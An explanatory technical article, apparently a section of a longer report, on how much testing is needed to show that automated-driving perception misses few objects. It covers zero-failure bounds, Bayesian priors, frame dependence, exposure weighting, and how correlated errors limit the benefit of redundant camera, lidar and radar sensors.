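$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{reported}(x) \wedge \text{stays in view}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}\,\text{reported}(x)\big)$$

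**G** means "always" and **F** with the range [1,3] means "at least once in the next three frames". The rule allows a gap of at most two frames. Software can check it on any amount of driving, but somebody has to define "stays in view" so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van does not count as a miss.

Learned assertions replace hand-written rules with patterns from labelled recordings. If pedestrians in those recordings almost never first appear in the middle of an open road, the software can flag a track that begins there, because the component probably missed that person earlier. But if the training labels also begin too late, the software may not flag late detections.

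How many misses these checks can find depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose 100 pedestrians are each visible for 50 frames, and the component misses 500 of the 5,000 appearances. Five pedestrians whom it never reports account for 250 misses, late detections for 150, and gaps between detections for 100. A gap check can find at most a fifth of the misses. A rule about sudden appearances could also find the late detections, but the half that come from the five unreported pedestrians would remain hidden.

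**Metamorphic tests** change the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. If a tester mirrors an image, the detector should find the same pedestrians on the opposite side. The test exposes a miss when the detector finds a pedestrian in only one version, but not when it overlooks the pedestrian in both. Testers can avoid this problem by inserting an artificial pedestrian at a known position, but the test then measures how well the detector finds inserted people, who may lack the shadows or blur of real ones.

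Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, score a detector by running it on several altered versions of an image and measuring how closely its boxes overlap. On two public datasets, including KITTI, the score had over 90 per cent congruence with F1 and two other measures that need labels. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, compare a detector's final boxes with the candidate boxes it generated before removing duplicates. Their method estimates overall performance more accurately than earlier label-free methods. Both methods can help engineers notice that a detector has become worse in a new city, but neither counts misses. A pedestrian for whom the network never proposes a box has no effect on either score.

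Comparing separate systems can expose misses that last for a whole encounter. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes a monitor that does this for redundant perception components during driving. In the lane-keeping study, Yang and colleagues found 216 seconds per hour in which the display showed the lane as detected while the separate camera had low confidence. In half of the low-confidence episodes that lasted at least two seconds, the display never showed a problem, so a check that looked only for changes in the display would have missed them.

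### Sampling the scenes where nothing was reported

Checking a random sample of scenes, as recommended earlier for reference data, also makes these estimates less dependent on assumptions. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) applied sampling to image detectors. A person inspects batches of sampled image sections that the detector rejected until they have found a set number of objects. If they find 10 pedestrians in 200,000 sections, and the detector rejected a million, it missed about 50.

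The same approach can test the independence assumption in the three-sensor example. No sensor reported anything in 8,734 steps. One of these steps contains an object if the sensors miss objects independently, and 51 do if the sensors share a blind spot in fog. Testers could check 500 of these steps, picked at random, against a reference that can detect pedestrians in fog, such as satellite positioning on everyone taking part in the test. They would find about three objects if the blind spot exists, and probably none if the misses are independent. The chance of finding none despite the blind spot is about 5 per cent.

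The sample can be this small because the blind spot in the example is large. If all the sensors missed an object in only one of every 100,000 apparently empty steps, a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no such miss, and the testers could not tell whether the model was right.

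## How much testing shows that the miss rate is low?

The longer a test runs without a miss, the lower the miss rate it can support. A short calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a given miss rate, and for the rates in safety targets that number is enormous.

### No misses in n trials

Suppose a component misses an object with probability α in each of n independent trials. The chance that it completes all of them without a miss is (1 − α)ⁿ. If testers accept a chance of at most δ that such a component passes, they need

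$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

When δ = 0.05, testers need about 3/α trials for small α, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − α) is close to −α. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a miss probability of 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a miss by the exact formula and 300 by the rule.

A component with a miss probability of 1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. This does not make it 95 per cent probable that a component with 299 clean trials has a miss probability below 1 per cent. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one in five of the sensors that companies test is good enough, and a good sensor has a 50 per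 cent chance of passing, while one that is not good enough has a 5 per cent chance. Then about 29 per cent of the sensors that pass are not good enough.

Components within the limit often fail the test too. One that misses 0.5 per cent of objects, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a component must miss no more than about one object in 2,800.

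### From trials to hours

Safety targets usually limit the number of misses per hour. If misses occur independently at a constant rate λ, their number in t hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λt). The test length is then

$$t \ge \frac{-\ln\delta}{\lambda}$$

To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with δ = 0.05, testers need 3.0 × 10⁷ hours without a miss.

Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability that the sensor meets its target. They count false alarms and wrong positions as errors, as well as misses, but the calculation is the same for misses alone. They represent uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x misses in t hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t. They start with Jeffreys' prior (a = 0.5, b = 0), a standard choice when there is no earlier information. The probability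 that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour then reaches 95 per cent after 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without a miss, which is about 2,200 years of continuous driving for a single car.

This test time is a third shorter than in the first calculation, although the tester has no additional evidence. The reduction of 11 million hours comes entirely from Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to very low rates. If the analyst starts with a = 1 instead, which Berk and colleagues also consider defensible, the required time is again 3.0 × 10⁷ hours.

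### The approval trap

Berk and colleagues call such a test infeasible in most practical contexts. Engineers call this problem the approval trap. A developer may have built a sufficiently safe system and still be unable to prove its safety before release.

The best-known version concerns whole vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research organisation RAND, starts from the US fatality rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles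 without one would be enough to show that automated cars cause no more of them.

The argument is older than the RAND report. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Strigini (2025) recalls that he and Bev Littlewood made it in 1993 about software in airliners. They found that flights before certification added almost nothing to confidence that the accident rate was below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

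In the same exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones objected to the fleet of 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, the 275 million miles would take about five months. But 100,000 cars would be on the road before anyone had shown them to be safe. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove before mass use, whereas a large fleet's record shows how safe the cars have been after mass use begins.

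Berk and colleagues see redundant sensors as a possible way to shorten the test, provided their errors are nearly independent. Other ways of shortening it use evidence from outside the test or treat the test data as stronger evidence than they are.

### What a single miss does to the claim

If the sensor has one miss in the planned 1.92 × 10⁷ hours, the 95 per cent limit on its miss rate doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the sensor fails to meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The next table shows how long the test must be to meet the same target if testers allow for a given number of misses.

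| Misses allowed | Hours needed, starting with a = 1 | Hours needed, Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 19 million |
| 1 | 47 million | 39 million |
| 2 | 63 million | 55 million |
| 10 | 170 million | 163 million |

The starting point matters less as misses accumulate, because the data then determine most of the result.

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no misses, see one, and then extend the test to the length for one miss, they give an inadequate sensor a second chance to pass. With the figures in the middle column, a sensor exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Further extensions would raise that percentage.

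### Why frames are not separate trials

The frames in a recording of a single pedestrian show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a detector that finds or misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably do the same in the next. The frames therefore should not be counted as independent trials. If they were, 299 frames without a miss, which a camera records in about 15 seconds at 20 frames a second, would be enough to show a miss probability below 1 per cent.

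Berk and colleagues attribute this dependence to effects that last for several measurement cycles, such as a low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light. Slower changes in conditions such as the weather alter the error rate itself for minutes or hours.

Ignoring the dependence between cycles is particularly dangerous for misses that last long enough to matter. Suppose a system runs 20 cycles a second, errors begin once an hour, and each error has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next cycle. Runs of at least three errors then occur once every four hours. A tester who treated the cycles as independent would expect one such run in about five billion hours. Berk and colleagues therefore count each run of a given length as one event. These events are rare and usually far apart, so the Poisson formula approximately holds.

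How strongly frames depend on one another also varies with the cause of the error. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers errors in locating an oncoming car. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but a problem caused by the car's reflective surface persists for as long as the car is in view.

### The same recordings, counted by frame and by sequence

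Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit can change a test's result. They asked whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. Their target limits wrong detections, not misses. On average, at most a share α of the detections accepted in a frame may be wrong. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

For both KITTI and nuScenes, they trained four copies of the same network and kept a detection only if at least three copies contributed a box. They measured uncertainty by how much the boxes differed and by how low the copies' confidence was. They then selected a threshold on recordings from one condition and used it unchanged in another, switching in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets with their separately trained detectors.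 A statistical test with an error probability of 5 per cent could show that the target was met, show that it was exceeded, or be inconclusive.

When Patel and Jung counted each frame as a unit, 168 of 240 results were decisive, compared with five when they counted each recorded sequence as a unit. The 240 results include five random divisions of the same recordings, so they are not 240 separate experiments.

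When Patel and Jung counted results by frame, many thresholds failed under new conditions. After a change to far objects or rain, the detector exceeded a limit of 10 per cent, which they included only for exploration, in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two measures of uncertainty. It exceeded the strictest limit they could test, 1 per cent, in all five divisions only when they moved a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. Transferred thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit rejected at least 71 per cent of the correct detections.

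The results in rain also showed a weakness in a common quality measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections. The measure rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, although the share of wrong detections among all detections grew from 33 to 42 per cent. An engineer who looked only at this measure would not have seen that the threshold might fail.

None of these failures remained when counted by sequence rather than by frame. All five decisive results came from nuScenes and showed that the detector met the exploratory limit of 10 per cent. The frame-level findings may still be correct, but the recordings contain too few separate situations to prove them.

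The zero-failure bound shows how large the shortage is. The test can err in two directions, by wrongly showing that the target is met or that it is exceeded, so each direction gets half of the 5 per cent. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.025,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.99} = \frac{-3.689}{-0.01005} \approx 367.04$$

and testers need 368 independent sequences in each condition, plus 299 others to select the threshold. Patel and Jung had 67 nuScenes scenes for the test. Even if all 67 had been free of errors, they could have shown only that the share of wrong detections was below 5.4 per cent. For rain there were at most 12 test scenes, which could have supported a limit of 26 per cent.

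A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, so 368 of them amount to only about two hours of recording. But the scenes have to come from separate situations, and Patel and Jung point out that different nuScenes scenes may come from one continuous drive, with the same day, vehicle and weather.

Counting by sequence may be too strict, because 40 frames of a scene contain somewhat more information than one. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much. If N frames come from sequences of m frames each, and frames from the same sequence have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

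$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. The 67 scenes contain about 2,680 frames. These are worth about 550 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, but only 130 if it is 0.5. Patel and Jung leave measuring this dependence to future work, and until somebody has done so for a given detector, the sequence is the safer unit.

The bound does not depend on the type of error, so testers can use the same formula for the separate target on misses discussed earlier. A detector that overlooks a parked car in one frame is likely to overlook it in the next, just as it is likely to repeat a false box. Patel and Jung's own detectors would fall far short of a strict target for misses. Before any rejection by threshold, they found 86 per cent of the labelled cars in KITTI and 40 per cent in nuScenes, where the networks had received only about half the usual training. These figures include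 cars at any distance, however well hidden.

### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

A single miss rate for all driving is valid only for the mix of conditions in the test. Salay and colleagues therefore split the rate by condition and weight each part by its exposure, the share of relevant driving in which the condition occurs:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_j P(\text{miss} \mid \text{condition } j)\,P(\text{condition } j)$$

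The conditions must not overlap, and one of them covers all the driving that the others don't. The following miss rates are invented, but the weather shares for the first operating region come from Berk and colleagues' example.

| | Sun or cloud | Rain | Snow | Overall misses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per million hours | 1 | 4 | 20 | |
| Share of test driving | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1.3 |
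| Share of driving in region A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Share of driving in region B | 65% | 15% | 20% | 5.3 |

A tester who divided all misses by all test hours would report 1.3 misses per million hours, about half the true rate in region A and a quarter of the true rate in region B. Snow accounts for 5 per cent of the driving in region A but over 40 per cent of the misses.

Testers can avoid the error by driving in the same mix of conditions as future customers will. Berk and colleagues' plan includes 960,000 hours in snow out of the 1.92 × 10⁷ hours calculated above. Testers can also record rare conditions more often than they occur and apply the weights afterwards, as with the targeted drives in fog described earlier. Patel and Jung add that a component that meets its target in every condition also meets it in any mix of them, as long as driving within each condition resembles the recordings.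 But showing that a component meets the target in each of four kinds of weather would take 1.92 × 10⁷ hours in each, or four times as many hours overall.

Some exposure figures already exist. Salay and colleagues suggest getting figures for rain, visibility and sunlight from weather services, and for car colours and shapes from sales statistics. They warn that the figures vary by region and can depend on the driving situation, as in the earlier example of pedestrians in fog.

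To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues add a margin to the measured miss share m from N frames:

$$z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

where z is 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. This works only if the frames are independent and the component has missed something. If it has missed nothing, m is zero, the margin is zero too, and the formula implies that the component never misses. In that case testers need the zero-failure bound.

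Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied a Bayesian version of this approach to a camera detector and 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They counted each labelled person as a trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
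| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure does not show the weakness in fog, and it looks more certain than it is. When Herd and colleagues combined the estimates for the separate situations into a weighted average, their uncertainty score was 21 times as high as for the pooled data. The average stayed at 65.3 per cent, so the weighting did not correct for any difference between the dataset and real traffic. To correct for such a difference, testers need exposure figures from the region where the cars will drive.

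The estimate for fog is based on only 22 people, several of whom may have been in the same image. It is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If 1 per cent of the people in clear daytime images were mislabelled "fog, dawn or dusk", the estimated share of people detected in fog would rise from 25 to 51 per cent. Herd and colleagues tested such mix-ups and also found that wrongly assigned data from easy conditions made the detector look better in hard ones, especially where there were few data.

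### Using evidence from before the test

Developers normally have some reason to think a system is safe before they test it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious way to include this evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the system meets its engineering goal". Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

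Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the confidence that the system meets it, and p the higher rate that the test should rule out. In the worst case for a test without failures, the system either meets the goal exactly or lies just above p. After t hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)e^{-pt}}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example, with a goal 100 times better than the human fatality rate. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the goal has been met, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. At 10 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

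For a sensor with a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives these test lengths for 95 per cent confidence:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Hours without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows that an assessor who is already 95 per cent confident doesn't need to drive at all, so the prior evidence needs as much scrutiny as the test. No amount of driving without failures can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

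Zhao and colleagues accept several kinds of prior evidence: the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, simulated driving without failures (to the extent that the simulation is trustworthy), and formal verification. They expect the strongest support from simple safety subsystems that stop the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians offers no such support, because nobody can fully specify what it should recognise. For a perception component, 90 per cent confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore be very hard to justify.

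A single failure can also remove the benefit. In the example that required 69 million miles, one death raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The formula includes a lowest possible death rate, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In the worst case, a system that meets its goal has this rate, so a death is strong evidence that the system does not meet the goal.

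When a test produces no failures, choosing a prior for convenience can matter a great deal, as Jeffreys' prior did when it shortened the sensor test by 11 million hours. Zhao and colleagues describe a less obvious mistake, which is to take the worst-case prior for one question and use it for another. Suppose the sensor in the table has driven one million hours without a miss, and the assessor was 90 per cent confident before the test that it met the goal. The prior that gives the highest expected miss rate places the remaining 10 per cent at about 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. A million hours without a miss are strong evidence against such a high rate, so this prior gives 96 per cent confidence that the sensor is within its limit. The prior that gives the lowest confidence places the 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁷, a rate that a million hours do little to rule out, and the result is 91 per cent. An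 analyst who used the first prior to calculate confidence would stop testing 6.5 million hours too early while believing the calculation was conservative.

### What remains valid after a software update

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which Strigini says is normally wrong. Developers retrain perception networks often, and a new version may miss objects that the old one found.

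Some of the evidence remains valid after an update to the component. Salay and colleagues separate what depends on the component from what doesn't. Testers have to measure the miss rate in each condition again, but they can usually keep the exposure figures and the analysis of which misses are dangerous. An exception is a car whose planner avoids roads where the detector is weak, because a better detector may change where the car drives.

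Testers can often measure the new miss rates by replaying the old recordings. But if engineers corrected the software because of a miss in those recordings, they have adapted it to the test set, and a replay without misses does not count as failure-free testing. Testers then need new recordings to show that the overall miss rate is low.

Without a replay, the value of the old test depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a death, again assuming 90 per cent prior confidence that it meets its goal.

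| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1 per cent, the new version needs more than a quarter as much driving as the original test. With a doubt of 80 per cent, it needs more driving than the old version did. This is because the 90 per cent confidence applied to the old version, and the assessor has only the comparison to support the new one. If independent evidence also supported 90 per cent confidence in the new version, testing it from scratch would take only 69 million miles. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to another city and the doubt is about the roads.

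A long series of improvements still leaves doubt about the latest version's miss rate. Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that a falling trend, for example in how often safety drivers have to take over, continues in the latest version. Even if most updates reduce the failure rate, a single update can increase it sharply, and a forecast based on earlier versions would not reflect this until the next failure occurred.

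## Do redundant sensors reduce the testing needed?

Showing that one sensor makes fewer than one error in 10 million hours takes about 19 million hours of driving without an error. Redundant sensors may reduce the driving needed. If a camera, a lidar and a radar can each detect a pedestrian alone, and rarely miss the same one, each can miss pedestrians fairly often while the three together almost never do. Testers would then only have to show that each sensor meets a modest target. However, the few available measurements suggest that sensors fail together much too often for the largest reductions in testing.

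### Splitting a strict target into modest ones

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper that introduced RSS, aim for at most one accident caused by the car in a billion hours. They propose three sensing systems, developed separately and based on different technologies. Each decides whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority prevails, so a danger goes unnoticed only if at least two systems miss it. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p, and any two miss the same one with probability at most c × p². There are three pairs, so

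$$P(\text{miss}) \le 3\,c\,p^2$$

The factor c is 1 if the systems fail independently. The same bound applies to false alarms, so the combined bound for both kinds of error is 6cp². With c = 1, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is enough to bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testers need on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

The factor c can be very large even when joint failures seem rare. If each system misses one danger in 100,000, and a second system also misses one in 100 of the dangers the first misses, then c is 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the goal.

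### How many sensors must agree?

A k-out-of-n vote passes an object to the planner if at least k of the n sensors report it. It therefore misses an object when at least n − k + 1 sensors miss it. If each sensor misses with probability q, independently of the others, the vote's miss probability is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

A false alarm requires at least k sensors to report the same ghost, so the sum starts at k and uses the sensors' false-alarm probability. The next table is for three hypothetical sensors that each miss 1 per cent of objects and report a ghost in 1 per cent of empty regions.

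| Reports required | Misses per million objects | Ghosts per million empty regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 29,701 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 3 of 3 | 29,701 | 1 |

Requiring only one report almost eliminates misses, but the car would brake for every sensor's ghosts. The majority vote reduces both errors.

Berk and colleagues applied the majority vote to a target of 10⁻⁹ misses an hour. With three independent sensors, each is allowed to miss about once in 670 hours, which a test of around 1,000 hours can show. Testing the target directly would take about two billion hours. In *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) more cautiously say that this approach can "potentially" make validation feasible.

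All three sensors have to be working, but Berk and colleagues point out that a camera may be too weak at night and a lidar may be dirty. They suggest calculating with three sensors for, for example, 80 per cent of the time and two for the rest. If the vote still requires two reports, both remaining sensors must detect the object. With the figures in the table, the overall miss probability then rises 14-fold, from 0.03 to 0.42 per cent.

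The sensors must also be able to do the same job. A radar that measures an object's position and a camera that identifies it complement each other, but neither can replace the other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) adds that a car may have a capability overall and still lack it in one region around it. For example, three forward-facing sensors cannot detect a cyclist approaching from behind.

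### The effect of a small correlation

For sensors with the same small error probability, the error correlation ρ is roughly the chance that one sensor fails when another has failed. Berk and colleagues calculated how ρ affects the amount of testing needed for three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, with a system target of 10⁻⁷ errors an hour. The rows below for ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 extend their calculation using the same model.

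| Correlation | Errors allowed per sensor | Test hours without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 20 hours | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 3,000 hours | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 300,000 hours | 570,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.6 million hours | 5.1 million |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 1 in 10 million hours | 19.2 million |

They also reversed the question and assumed each sensor has an error rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. If the sensors were independent, the system's rate would be 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A correlation of 0.00001 raises this about seven million times, to 3 × 10⁻¹². The factor is so large because the independent rate is so small. The system still fails about 30,000 times less often than one sensor, so redundancy still greatly improves safety. But even with this small correlation, testers can't calculate the system's error rate by multiplying the sensors' rates.

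For correlations of 0.01 and above, the calculation uses the beta-binomial model. It gives each measurement cycle its own error probability, which all the sensors share, and within the cycle they err independently. Most cycles have a probability close to zero, but a few, perhaps in heavy rain, have a high one. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean p, and the more they vary, the higher the correlation. The probability that exactly j of n sensors err is

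$$P(j) = \binom{n}{j}\,\frac{B(\theta_1 + j,\ \theta_2 + n - j)}{B(\theta_1, \theta_2)}, \qquad \theta_1 = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad \theta_2 = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

where B is the beta function. If the three sensors in the voting example had a correlation of 0.1, the majority vote would miss 0.29 per cent of objects instead of 0.03. The vote that needs only one report would miss about 200 times as many as before.

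The model has several limitations, most of which Berk and colleagues state. It becomes numerically unusable at very small correlations, so they used a different model below 0.01. It assumes that every sensor has the same error rate and every pair of sensors has the same correlation, which doesn't fit conditions such as fog that affect camera and lidar but hardly affect radar. In their 2018 paper, they warn that the model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence. Real fusion software is also more complex than a vote. Berk and colleagues expect it to perform better, which would make their results conservative, but they do not model the errors that fusion introduces.

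### Why different sensors miss the same object

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect sensors to fail nearly independently because they have different weaknesses. Bad weather impairs cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. They acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the two rarely make the same kind of error, because in these conditions the camera misses objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there.

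That is only partly true, since fog also shortens a lidar's range. Even if sensors fail independently in any given weather, their misses can still be correlated overall. Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and one in 10 in dense fog, and that 0.1 per cent of encounters happen in such fog. Each then misses about 2 in 10,000 overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 25 million encounters. Instead, both do so once in 100,000, which is a correlation of 0.05. As with reference data, testers can correct for this correlation only in conditions they have identified.

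Unusual objects cause a similar problem. A person in a bulky costume may be unlike the training data of both a camera network and a lidar network, even though both sensors recorded the person clearly. Gaps in shared training labels can also affect two sensors' networks in the same way that they affect a detector and its reference.

Faults in shared equipment can also defeat redundancy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before fusion begins. It also describes how bad weather combined with a worn or displaced sensor can resemble ordinary clutter and escape checks designed for single faults. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore requires developers to analyze whether the channels are independent before setting separate targets for each.

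### Measured correlations

The newest measurements come from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The correlations in the last column come from their counts.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
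|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The overall correlation is partly due to both detectors missing distant objects. Within 10 metres the correlation is much lower, at 0.16, and the camera found two thirds of the objects that the lidar missed. That is a substantial benefit, but 0.16 is still 1,600 times the correlation in Berk's 5,900-hour example. If the same correlation held at the far lower error rates of a safety target, a majority vote of three such sensors would need about 7.5 million test hours instead of 19.2 million.

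The correlation among rare misses of nearby, visible pedestrians could be lower, or it could be higher if most of those misses happen in fog. The detectors missed so much partly because the count includes distant and hidden objects, and a badly placed box counted as a miss. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, and they leave radar, the sensor least affected by fog, to future work.

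Two other comparisons suggest that cameras and lidar have different weaknesses, though neither gives a correlation between their misses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that success in detecting pedestrians depended more on distance and apparent size for camera detectors, and more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes for lidar detectors. *VaLID* (2024) reports that camera models found some objects in KITTI that a lidar model had missed.

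In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much error correlation comes from the neural networks themselves. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The errors had a correlation of 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Using a different network design made almost no difference. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. Penalising shared errors during training reduced it further, to 0.15, but made some networks almost useless. These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the figures do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results do show that separate training data and software are not enough to make errors independent.

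### The effort of proving independence

For two systems with the same small error probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx p^2 + \rho\,p$$

When ρ is much larger than p, the second term dominates. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that testing perception directly against human safety would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

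Testers would also have to prove that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving it low enough for the full saving takes about as much data as the direct test. Berk's example shows why. To show that a second sensor fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of the first sensor's failures, testers need about 30,000 failures of the first with none shared by the second. At one failure every 3,000 hours, that takes 90 million hours, or 30 million if testers assume the same correlation for all three pairs and combine the data. Verifying the assumption behind the 5,900-hour test would therefore take longer than the 19.2 million hours the test was supposed to save.

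Testers can collect failures faster by staging difficult scenes. If the camera misses a mannequin in 1,000 staged runs and the radar detects it every time, the radar probably misses fewer than 0.3 per cent of such cases. This is useful evidence, but only for the staged conditions. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a simpler measure for comparing combinations of detectors: one minus the share of errors in each image that all the detectors make, averaged over the images. This measure also depends on which images the testers choose.

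### When one network combines the raw data

The redundancy argument applies only if each sensor system can produce its own object list. Many modern detectors instead combine camera and lidar data in one network before detecting anything. Such a network has no separate camera result to test, and switching off the lidar doesn't produce one, because the network learned to work with both. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that testers can only test this design directly, as a single system.

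A network that fuses the sensor data often detects more accurately than separate detectors whose results are combined afterwards. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector alone scored 65.5 mAP and the camera detector 55.0. Combining their detections gave 66.7, while four networks that fused the data earlier scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The networks differ in other ways, so fusion does not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who chooses separate channels to simplify the safety argument may have to accept less accurate detection.

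Cao and colleagues also tried to make the fused networks easier to examine. They gave each network a map of how reliable the camera and lidar are at each position around the car, which raised the scores by up to 1.3 points. Engineers can inspect this map before release and compare it with data. But the network combines the map with learned weights, so it is still one channel rather than two.

### Separate channels or cameras alone

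Mobileye, the driver-assistance company that Shashua heads, builds one system from cameras and another from radar and lidar. Each produces its own model of the surroundings, according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a system designed to need all its sensors may fail when mud covers the camera or metal plates in the road confuse the radar, whereas two complete systems can each drive the car. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. The comparison assumes that the two sensor systems fail for unrelated reasons, as phones usually do, but this is in question because both systems have to work in the same fog.

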